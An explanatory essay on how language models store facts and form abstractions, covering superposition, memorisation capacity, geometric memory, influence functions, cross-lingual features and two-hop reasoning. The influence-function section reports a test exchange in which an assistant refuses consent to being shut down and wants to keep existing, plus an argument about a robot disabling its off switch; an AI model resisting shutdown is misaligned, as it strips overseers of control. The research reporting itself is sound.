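The three animals did not fit because the space had only two dimensions. A language model has the same problem because it must represent more than 50,000 tokens, plus any number of abstract concepts, in vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but many more fit if they only need to be nearly at right angles. A direction that stands for one property or concept is called a feature, and storing more features than dimensions is called superposition.

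Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied superposition with a toy network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and is trained to recover the list from them. Some features occur often and others rarely, as words do. By changing one training setting, the researchers could push the network towards either of two strategies. Under weak superposition, the network gives the most common features their own directions and drops the rest, so its errors come from the dropped features. Under strong superposition, it represents every feature, and its errors come from overlaps between their directions.

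Geometry limits how small those overlaps can be. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

which is close to 1/√m when there are many more vectors than dimensions. The squared overlap, which determines the error in the toy network, therefore falls in proportion to 1/m. At a width of 1,000, a typical overlap is about 0.03, and at 4,000 it is about 0.016. With an overlap of 0.03, the ant would have added 0.03 to the spider's score for "six" rather than 0.6. (A real model stores far more than two facts, so many small contributions can still add up.) The number of directions that can stay this far apart grows roughly with the square of the width, so doubling the width makes room for about four times as many.

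Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in the matrix that converts the final vector into word scores. All the models used strong superposition, and their squared overlaps fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. The size-dependent part of their prediction error fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

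The smaller models had a direction for every token, as the larger ones did, but with more interference. This fits poorly with a simple version of the hypothesis, in which small models keep the common items and have no room for the rest, a pattern called weak superposition. Greater width could therefore improve recall by reducing interference, without adding associations or making them more abstract.

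However, the finding covers tokens in the output matrix, and nobody counted the abstract concepts in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the wider models were also deeper, and that processing in the layers must contribute to the error too. They suggest, but did not test, that two models with the same prediction error but different degrees of superposition might differ in reasoning. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers expect the benefit from reduced crowding to end when a model's width equals its vocabulary size, because every token could then have its own direction.

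### Bits per parameter

Superposition concerns the vectors. The number of facts that the weights can hold is a separate question, and researchers have measured it in bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew nearly all of these details at random, so a model could not guess one person's details from another's, and the amount of information was known exactly. Each person's details, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits of information. In a set of ten million people, names added 4 bits per person, for a total of 516 million bits.

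They trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people, then calculated how much each had stored:

R = [N log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of details, and P the number of parameters. The losses p₁ and p₂ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the details, respectively. The model gets full credit for the details if it predicts them all perfectly (p₂ = 0) and no credit if it can only guess (e^p₂ = S₀).

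When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models' peak capacity was about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, almost regardless of their depth or width. At that rate, storing the facts about the ten million people would take about 258 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

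In the same experiment, removing every feed-forward layer hardly changed capacity after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can store facts too. After 100 exposures, the same change cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, which suggests that feed-forward layers may be where a model learns facts most quickly.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation using random data instead of facts. They trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens, so there was nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. They calculated the amount memorised as the total bits in the sequences minus the bits needed to write them down with the trained model's help. As they added sequences, this amount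 rose and then levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.83. Both figures are lower bounds, since better training might have stored more.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels instead of random sequences, and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter. In all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which supports the part of the scale claim that larger models store more. The number of bits per parameter depends on what the model has to memorise and how often that material appears in training.

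None of these figures measures abstraction. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single fixed biography per person, capacity was only slightly below 2 bits per parameter. But their earlier work found that models could use almost none of the facts they learned from such uniform text in other tasks. Two models can therefore store nearly the same number of bits about the same people even if only one can do more than reproduce their biographies and answer questions about them.

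Limited capacity may encourage abstraction. When Morris and colleagues switched from random tokens to real text, their models began to improve on unseen text only once the training data exceeded what they could memorise. They mention a theory that a model that has run out of capacity has to share information between examples. If so, a larger model trained on the same text would start to generalise later, and the scale claim would need to assume that the training data grow along with the model, a premise that Hinton's compression argument also lacked.

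### Geometric memory

In the lookup account, the keys can be arbitrary. "Spider" and "ant" need different keys, but the directions of those keys carry no information about either animal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of storage in which the positions of vectors encode the knowledge. This is the most literal version of a "deeper association" in this literature, because the model links items that never appeared together in training.

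The task uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from a central root. The model memorises the graph one connection at a time by learning to name a neighbour of a given node. It also practises producing the path from the root to a given leaf, the last node of a path. The test uses leaves whose paths the model has never seen as a whole.

The first node after the root is the hard part, since the root has many neighbours and only one leads to the given leaf. From then on, each node has only one way forward. With a lookup, the model would have to find the node before the leaf, then the node before that, and so on for all ℓ steps of the path:

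v₁ = Predecessor^ℓ(v_leaf)

A network could carry out such a chain, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that it should be extremely hard to learn. The model gets feedback only on its final answer. A chain with one wrong step scores as badly as one with every step wrong, so training does not reward partial progress. With ten candidate operations at each step, a ten-step path would have ten billion possible combinations. The researchers do not prove that this task is hard, but they cite related proofs and many experiments in which networks failed to learn long compositions.

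After training on 75% of the paths, their models still learned to choose the right first node for unseen leaves, with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. Both transformers and Mamba, a different architecture, could do this. When earlier researchers put the graph in the prompt instead of the weights, similar models failed even on tiny graphs.

The embeddings, the vectors that represent the nodes, explained the result. Nodes on the same path had clustered together, including a leaf and a first node that the training data had never paired. Suppose a leaf on path A has the vector (0.9, 0.1), the first node of path A has (0.8, 0.2), and the first node of path B has (0.1, 0.9). The dot product of the leaf with A's first node is 0.74, and with B's it is 0.18, so comparing the two identifies the correct first node, regardless of the path's length.

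In their notation, where Φ(u) is the embedding of node u, the two kinds of memory score a pair of nodes differently:

lookup: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In a lookup, W records which pairs are connected, and the score is high only for neighbours. In geometric memory, the score reflects how close two nodes are in the whole graph, even if they are many steps apart. When the researchers froze the embeddings, so they could not move into clusters, the models failed to learn the multi-step task.

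The clusters also appeared, more weakly, in models trained only to name neighbours, so the path questions were not needed to produce them. When the researchers later trained such a model on first-node questions alone, it did well on unseen paths.

A shortage of space does not obviously explain the clusters either. The models were about 400 numbers wide, which a published estimate suggests is enough to store around 160,000 associations, more than the largest graphs required. On small graphs, models with frozen embeddings memorised every connection by lookup, so the same set-up had room for a lookup. The lookup was also easier to learn, taking two training steps while the geometry took 100 or more. The geometry also saved little space on certain graphs, for which the researchers calculate that a lookup needs at most twice as many bits.

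Noroozizadeh and colleagues have a partial explanation, based on a much simpler network that cannot hold a separate lookup matrix. The graph can be written as a table A, with a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 for every other pair. The ℓth power of A gives the number of ℓ-step routes between any two nodes. The strongest patterns in A, its top eigenvectors, increasingly dominate this power as ℓ grows. A pattern twice as strong as another in A is 64 times as strong after six steps. The simple network's embeddings settled on similar patterns and lost the weaker ones, so they contained long-range information although the network was trained only on single connections. This resembles how the months' calendar order reappeared after the month pairs were deleted from the table, except that the network's vectors could have more dimensions than the graph had nodes. It is still unknown why a full transformer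 learns the geometry when a lookup is available.

If language models store facts this way, they would answer some apparently multi-step questions without passing through the bridge entity, because training had already placed the question and the answer close together. This would be a strong form of deeper association, but also evidence against the claim that models chain facts to answer those questions.

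That condition is very uncertain. The models were small or medium-sized and trained from scratch on an artificial task. Every node was a single token, whereas an entity in real text may have several names, each made of several tokens. On the large graphs, the models also had to learn each connection in both directions because of the reversal curse. The clusters were no longer clearly visible when the researchers gave the input and output words separate vectors. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for both, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that LLaMA and Mistral do not.

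Closeness may also not be enough to answer most questions. On a path-star graph, a model only needs to know which nodes belong together. To find "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", it also needs to know how concepts are related, because "eight", "silk" and "fly" may all lie close to "spider", but only "eight" is a number of legs.

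## Whether larger models form more abstract concepts

Researchers have looked for signs of abstraction in the training documents that a model's answers depend on, because counting the bits of knowledge a larger model stores cannot show whether it also stores that knowledge more abstractly. The most influential documents should share words with the answer if the model has stored little more than wording, but should include documents about the same thing in different words if it has stored concepts. Researchers have also looked inside models for features that respond to a concept in any language, and have tested whether models can still do familiar tasks after the tasks are altered.

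### What one more document would change

An influence function estimates, without retraining, what a document contributed to a model. Training the model with and without the document would measure this directly, but doing so for millions of documents is impractical. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

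Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts its N training documents. Suppose we add a document z with a small weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The influence of z on the parameters is the rate at which the best θ moves as ε rises from zero:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how fast the loss on the new document rises as each parameter increases. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters to reduce that loss. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives describing how sharply the average loss curves around the current parameters. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameters move less in directions where the loss curves sharply, since moving far in those directions would worsen the model's predictions on other documents.

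A one-parameter model illustrates the formula. Suppose the training data are four numbers with a mean of 5, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is 5. If we add the number 10, its gradient is 5 − 10 = −5 and the Hessian is 1. With ε = 1/4, the formula predicts that θ will rise by 1.25, but the true mean rises by only 1. The formula assumes that a document's effect is proportional to its weight, which is more accurate when there is more data. With 1,000 numbers instead of four, the predicted rise is 0.005 and the true rise is 0.004995.

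To find the effect on an output f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, we multiply by the gradient of f:

influence on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Grosse and colleagues report influence on a scale where 1 means that adding one copy of the document would raise the answer's log-probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent, so each weight matrix gets its own smaller table. It also assumes that a matrix's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, so that table can be built from two much smaller ones. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its full table would have 16 trillion entries,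 but the two small tables have only 1 million and 16 million. EK-FAC then improves the estimate by remeasuring the curvature along each of the table's main directions. The researchers applied it only to the feed-forward layers.

They still needed a gradient for every document they searched, and searching the whole training set would have taken as much computation as training the model again. To reduce the computation, they compressed the gradients for many questions until all of them fitted in memory, then computed each document's gradient once and compared it with all the compressed gradients. They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens.

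Earlier work had found that influence functions often predict the results of retraining poorly. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, but developers stop before that point, and a large network usually has many equally good sets. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates more narrowly, as predictions of how the finished model would change if it learned the new document while staying close to its present weights and outputs. On an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC predicted this change about as accurately as a much slower standard method. But these predictions leave out any large reorganisation of the model's representations during training, and abstract concepts may well form that way.

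### From shared phrases to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one test, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant replies that it does not consent and wants to go on existing and learning.

For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was a news article about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing". Another was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to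 stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. Both were about trying to stay alive, though neither shared many words with the exchange.

The researchers found similar differences for other texts:

| Text | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to a word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit about clips that hold up an elevator | A puzzle about the average number of friends |
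| Binary search program with variables renamed A, B, C and so on | Text that repeats A, B and C | A binary search in another programming language |
| Joke biography of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about remixing a song by Nickelback, a band the joke mentions | A comic piece about border controls between island townships after Brexit |
| Refusal to trade an assistant's safety for helpfulness | A comment containing "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing the goals of AI agents |

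These are partly chosen illustrations. For the largest model, the friends puzzle ranked second, behind a trigonometry problem, and the binary search ranked third.

The largest model also depended less on any one passage than the smallest did. One extra copy of the "race to the bottom" comment would nearly double the probability that the smallest model assigns to the assistant's refusal. For the largest model, one extra copy of its top passage, the article on AI agents, would raise that probability by only about 13%.

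The models differed much less on simple facts. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passages for both the smallest and the largest model contained the key terms, and for such facts the top 100 passages often included the necessary information at every model size. For famous quotations, the top passages in all the models were near-identical copies. The smallest model drew on irrelevant text when the material called for a theme, a method or a tone, rather than a simple fact or a quotation.

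Many of the test texts came from an assistant larger than any of the four models, which weakens the comparison. The 810-million-parameter model would probably never have generated a careful refusal to trade safety for helpfulness. If it could interpret little of that text, a shared phrase may have been the only thing that could make the text more likely. Part of the contrast could therefore reflect the models' general capability rather than how abstract their concepts were.

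The researchers also usually left out passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did this for every model, but such passages would count against abstraction in a large model. Grosse and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the influence of those passages is real or an error in the method.

The greater abstraction in the larger models is probably not due to more training text, although larger models often train on more. Grosse and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) as the source of their models. That paper describes a series with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, pretrained for 850 billion tokens. The intermediate sizes in the two papers differ, so the match is not exact, but the smallest and largest models apparently were trained on the same amount of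 text. The largest still used far more computation on each token, so the comparison supports an effect of scale in general better than an effect of storage capacity in particular.

### Across languages, layers and word order

Translation is a cleaner test, because an English passage and a Korean question share almost no words. For each model, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages that most influenced it on the shutdown exchange, and the ten that most influenced it on a simple fact about water. They then translated the exchange and the fact into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English passages on the translations. That influence was almost zero in the smallest model and grew gradually across the four model sizes.

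This is better evidence for the scale claim than the shutdown passages alone, because shared wording cannot explain it and there is a trend across four models. But it covers only two texts, and the smallest model may have been too weak in Korean and Turkish to get from the words to the concept. It would then have failed the test even if its English concepts were highly abstract.

The abstract influence was concentrated in particular layers, although influence averaged over 50 texts was spread almost evenly through the largest model. Influence was mostly in the upper layers for simple facts and famous quotations, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. When the researchers recalculated influence separately for each third of the network, the most abstract matches came from the middle third. For the sentence about inflation, the middle third's top passage discussed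 economic indicators such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit, but did not mention the Consumer Price Index.

They ran the same comparison on a reply in which the assistant played a superintelligent AI. The upper third of the layers pointed to a management text about organisations that "survive and thrive", a phrase that also appeared in the reply. The middle third pointed to an argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. The smallest model had a roughly similar but less consistent division between layers.

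Larger models were still sensitive to word order. The researchers invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the sentence's influence fell sharply, and deleting everything except the name made no further difference. The little influence that remained therefore came from the name itself rather than its connection to the presidency.

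The same was true of translation. Passages with English first and Mandarin second strongly influenced a translation from English into Mandarin. Reversing the order reduced their influence, in one example from 0.116 to 0.030 in the largest model, hardly more than the 0.020 for a passage in Mandarin alone. The effect was consistent across model sizes. This is the reversal curse again, and it means that a model can link an English passage to a Korean text on the same theme while still learning facts in only one direction. (The researchers caution that models might overcome the problem during full training in ways that influence functions miss.)

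### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to test whether models draw on the same kinds of documents when reasoning as when recalling facts. They compared two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same data, so the training text cannot explain any difference between them.

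Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple math problems, and the models wrote out their steps. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. For every question, the researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answer.

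For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Lower-ranked documents contained intermediate results, such as "7 − 4 = 3", for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

The most influential documents for reasoning tended to explain or apply a method. For slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line, and a multiple-choice problem about the formula. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers, but those that helped with one factual question usually didn't help with another. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not retrieving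 worked answers.

The researchers' explanation for the fall from 55% to 30% is that the larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. The fall therefore may not mean that the larger model depended less on documents stating the answer.

The slope questions allow a fairer comparison of sizes, because both models answered the same 20 questions and could solve this kind of problem at least 80% of the time. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope were among the top 100 for 16 of the questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The larger model also drew more consistently on the same documents across slope questions. These results favour the scale claim, but the gap is small, and the 7-billion-parameter model was already relying on much more than shared wording. The larger model is five times the size of the smaller one,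 whereas the largest model in the earlier study was 64 times the size of the smallest. Much of the change could therefore happen below 7 billion parameters, but this is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and questions.

The search might still have missed the models' real sources, because it covered about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, and the worked answers that mattered most could have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant, and because the models should not need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. When they tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, the shared influence mostly disappeared. They acknowledge that some of the shared influence seemed to come from the format of the written steps.

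They also tested the approximation in a way the earlier study had not, by removing the documents their method ranked as influential from a finetuning dataset and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports using the rankings to find documents that affect performance, at least for finetuning, where retraining is feasible.

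A procedure for finding slopes is abstract in the sense that it works for any two points. But documents that helped the models find slopes generally did not help them solve linear equations, so the experiment provides no evidence of a general reasoning skill that the models apply across tasks. It also does not test whether the models can link one stored fact to another.

### Features shared between languages

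A model's internal features offer more direct evidence about its concepts than its training documents do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates a model's feed-forward layers with features that researchers can interpret. Theirs had 30 million features and imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted the model in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". They found that features for smallness and oppositeness, which were active in several languages, contributed to the answers. Of 27 features they classed as multilingual,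 20 were active for all three prompts, but only ten affected the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

To check that the model used these features, the researchers suppressed the features for antonyms and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again taken from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. These tests are stronger evidence than the activity of the features alone, because they show that the same internal change has the same effect on meaning across languages. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, so the intervention pushed the model outside its ordinary range.

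The researchers next measured how common such sharing is. They took paragraphs on many topics, translated them, and recorded which features were active for each version. If A and B are the sets of active features for a paragraph and its translation, then

overlap = (number of features in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

If the English version activates 60 features, the French version activates 50, and 30 features are common to both, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. As a baseline, the researchers calculated the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the two languages.

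Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. According to a summary by Anthropic, the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in the smaller model.

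This result agrees with the translation test on influence, which is notable because the two methods have little in common. It also counts against the simplest argument from compression, that the smaller model should have shared more because it has less room for separate copies.

But the comparison covers only two models, and they may have differed in more than size. The larger one may also have been better at French and Chinese, the same problem that affected the Korean and Turkish test. The overlap also depends on how the tool divides a model's activity into features. Suppose a tool found one feature for "spider" in a large model but separate English and French features in a small one. The small model would show less overlap even if its activity for the two words were nearly identical. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their tool reproduces the original model imperfectly, and that it gave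 them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Sharing mechanisms across languages does not seem to require a very large model. Anthropic notes that earlier research found hints of shared grammatical mechanisms in smaller models. *The Same but Different*, a study of English and Chinese models, reports evidence that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes the two languages share.

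Sharing representations across languages also does not require one dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations in models retrained on different mixtures of languages, even without English, and attributes this to the models' design. English can still be privileged in a particular model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, so Lindsey and colleagues described English as the default output.

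### Altered tasks

Researchers can also test for abstraction using only a model's answers, by changing a familiar task so that memorised answers no longer work. For example, 36 + 58 is 94 in base ten. In base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, the same sum is 105. A model that had learned the general rule for carrying should get both right, but one that had memorised ordinary sums should fail in base nine.

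The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers suggests why results may depend on what a test changes. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the sum while others compute its last digit. One last-digit feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict an end time from a start at minute 6 and a duration of about 39 minutes.

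The feature was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The feature is therefore abstract enough to work when the text doesn't mention addition, but it stores a result that holds only in base ten. In base nine, 6 + 8 ends in 5, not 4, so a model that had only memorised the sums of digit pairs in base ten would get it wrong. Such a model could pass a test that changes the wording of a sum and still fail one that changes the rule.

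Published results conflicted. Ruis and colleagues, reviewing work up to 2024, cite Webb and colleagues among those who found robust and versatile reasoning in language models, and Wu and colleagues among those who found brittle reasoning. They report that the studies of brittle reasoning shared the finding that success depends on how often similar problems appear in the training data. As with rare facts, this dependence on frequency does not by itself show that the models had only memorised.

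The reverse dictionary task tests a model on new wording by asking it to name what a description refers to. Xu and colleagues tried a misleading version on LLaMA3-70B. They showed the model a description paired with a meaningless label, such as a random string of letters, then asked it to name what the same description referred to. With no other examples, the model copied the label. As the researchers added correct pairs for other concepts, the model increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word.

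Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model infers concepts from their relations to one another rather than simply looking up words. The result rules out simple copying from the prompt, but the model could have recognised from the correct pairs that the task was to match definitions with words, then recalled a definition from its training. In another of their tests, scrambling the words of a description affected the model's predictions. This is harder to explain by word co-occurrence alone, because the description still contained the same words.

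Xu and colleagues repeated the main task on 66 other open models and found that larger models generally did better and made better use of the examples. These models also differed in their training data and design, so the trend does not isolate the effect of size. One exception was Qwen2-0.5B, which has only about half a billion parameters. It scored fairly high on their measure of complexity, which combines size with training data, so its score must depend heavily on its data. Yet its internal pattern of similarities between concepts was unlike that of LLaMA3-70B. The model may have been too small to benefit fully from so much text, though the researchers suggest that poor training data could also be the cause.

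## How a model chains two associations without writing anything down

A model that uses the same features for "small" in English, French and Chinese has a concept that does not depend on one wording. The chaining claim is that a model can also use one such concept to reach another. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", attention has combined "spins" and "webs" by the end of the description, and the feed-forward layers retrieve "spider", which is then present in the vectors of the middle layers. Later layers apply the relation "number of legs" to "spider", and the model outputs "8".

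Researchers read the vectors in the model's middle layers and then alter them to test whether the model follows this sequence or takes a shortcut straight from "webs" and "legs" to "eight".

### Reading a vector before the last layer

The logit lens takes W_U, the fixed table that turns a model's last vector into word scores, and applies it early, to a vector h from a middle layer:

logit lens: softmax(W_U · norm(h))

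Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "spider" ranks near the top, the vector probably carries information about spiders. The method works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, because the layers that follow transform the vector before the model produces its output. The direction that represents "spider" halfway through the model may not be the one that makes the last layer output "spider".

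*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for this with a new method, the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change to a middle-layer vector affects the final vectors, on average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

In this formula, h(ℓ, t) is the vector in layer ℓ at position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The derivative is a table that gives the effect of each number in the middle vector on each number in the final one. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 passages resembling the model's training text. They then used the result to translate a middle-layer vector before scoring words:

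Jacobian lens: softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves the vector unchanged.

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, and W_U uses the first as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider". If a middle layer contains (1, 0), the logit lens outputs "web". Suppose also that raising the first number by 1 in this layer raises the first number of the final vector by 0.2 and the second by 1. J(ℓ) then turns (1, 0) into (0.2, 1), so the Jacobian lens outputs "spider".

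Averaging over many passages separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In the prompt about legs, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8", so a derivative from this prompt alone would mix the concept of a spider with its number of legs. Few passages of ordinary text ask about legs, so the average leaves a general tendency to say "spider" eventually.

On one two-hop prompt, where the bridge entity was Mars and the answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output, was less useful here because it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, which hid the intermediate step.

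### Changing it

Finding "spider" in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that it does, researchers need activation patching, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts by restoring one intact vector in a damaged run. Researchers can also put a damaged vector into an intact run and measure how much less likely the right answer becomes.

The Jacobian lens allows a narrower change. It gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers measured how much of each direction a vector contained and exchanged the two amounts:

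h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V holds the two lens vectors, and c holds the two amounts. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", then h′ contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The rest of the vector is unchanged.

### Early evidence for two hops

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* used the logit lens to test LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The researchers measured the model's recall of him as the logit lens's log-probability for the first token of his name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then measured recall of Stevie Wonder again with a different description, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". Recall was higher with the right description in about 70% of cases, compared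 with 50% expected by chance.

Co-occurrence could explain part of this result, since "Superstition" and "Stevie Wonder" often appear together. The researchers also kept the song and changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". In the 7B model, the right description still produced higher recall than the altered one in 63% of cases at the best layer, compared with 71% when they changed the song. So the model's recall depended partly on the relation, and the co-occurrence of song and singer cannot explain that dependence.

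In the test of the second hop, strengthening the model's recall of Stevie Wonder moved its answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 60% of cases. Both hops worked in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated events with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so the averages give no sign that the model was more likely to manage one hop when it managed the other. The breakdown by type of question is more persuasive, because the evidence for a connected chain appeared in more than 80% of cases for up to 23% of the 52 types.

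Larger LLaMA-2 models were clearly more reliable at the first hop, working out whom a description referred to, but hardly better at the second, using what they knew about that person.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggested a reason why the second hop might fail. For queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it found that early layers identify John Lennon and later layers then look up his wife. If the model identifies Lennon, the bridge entity, late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact about Yoko Ono. This would help to explain why models sometimes fail to combine two facts they have stored. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that early studies improved the answers by copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, as expected if the missing facts were in layers the model had already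 passed.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a complete chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same interpretable features they had used to study opposites in three languages. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for capitals activated features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activated features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the later steps evidently used whichever state was represented.

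The same diagram also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. A chain and a shortcut can therefore both contribute to the same answer, so finding one does not rule out the other.

### Swapping the bridge entity

The Dallas circuit came from one carefully studied prompt, but with the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's researchers could run a similar test on many prompts and several newer models. They began with the spider prompt. "Spider" appeared in the readouts of the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" at every position changed the answer from 8 to 6. The prompt contained no information about ants, so the number of legs had to come from the model's weights.

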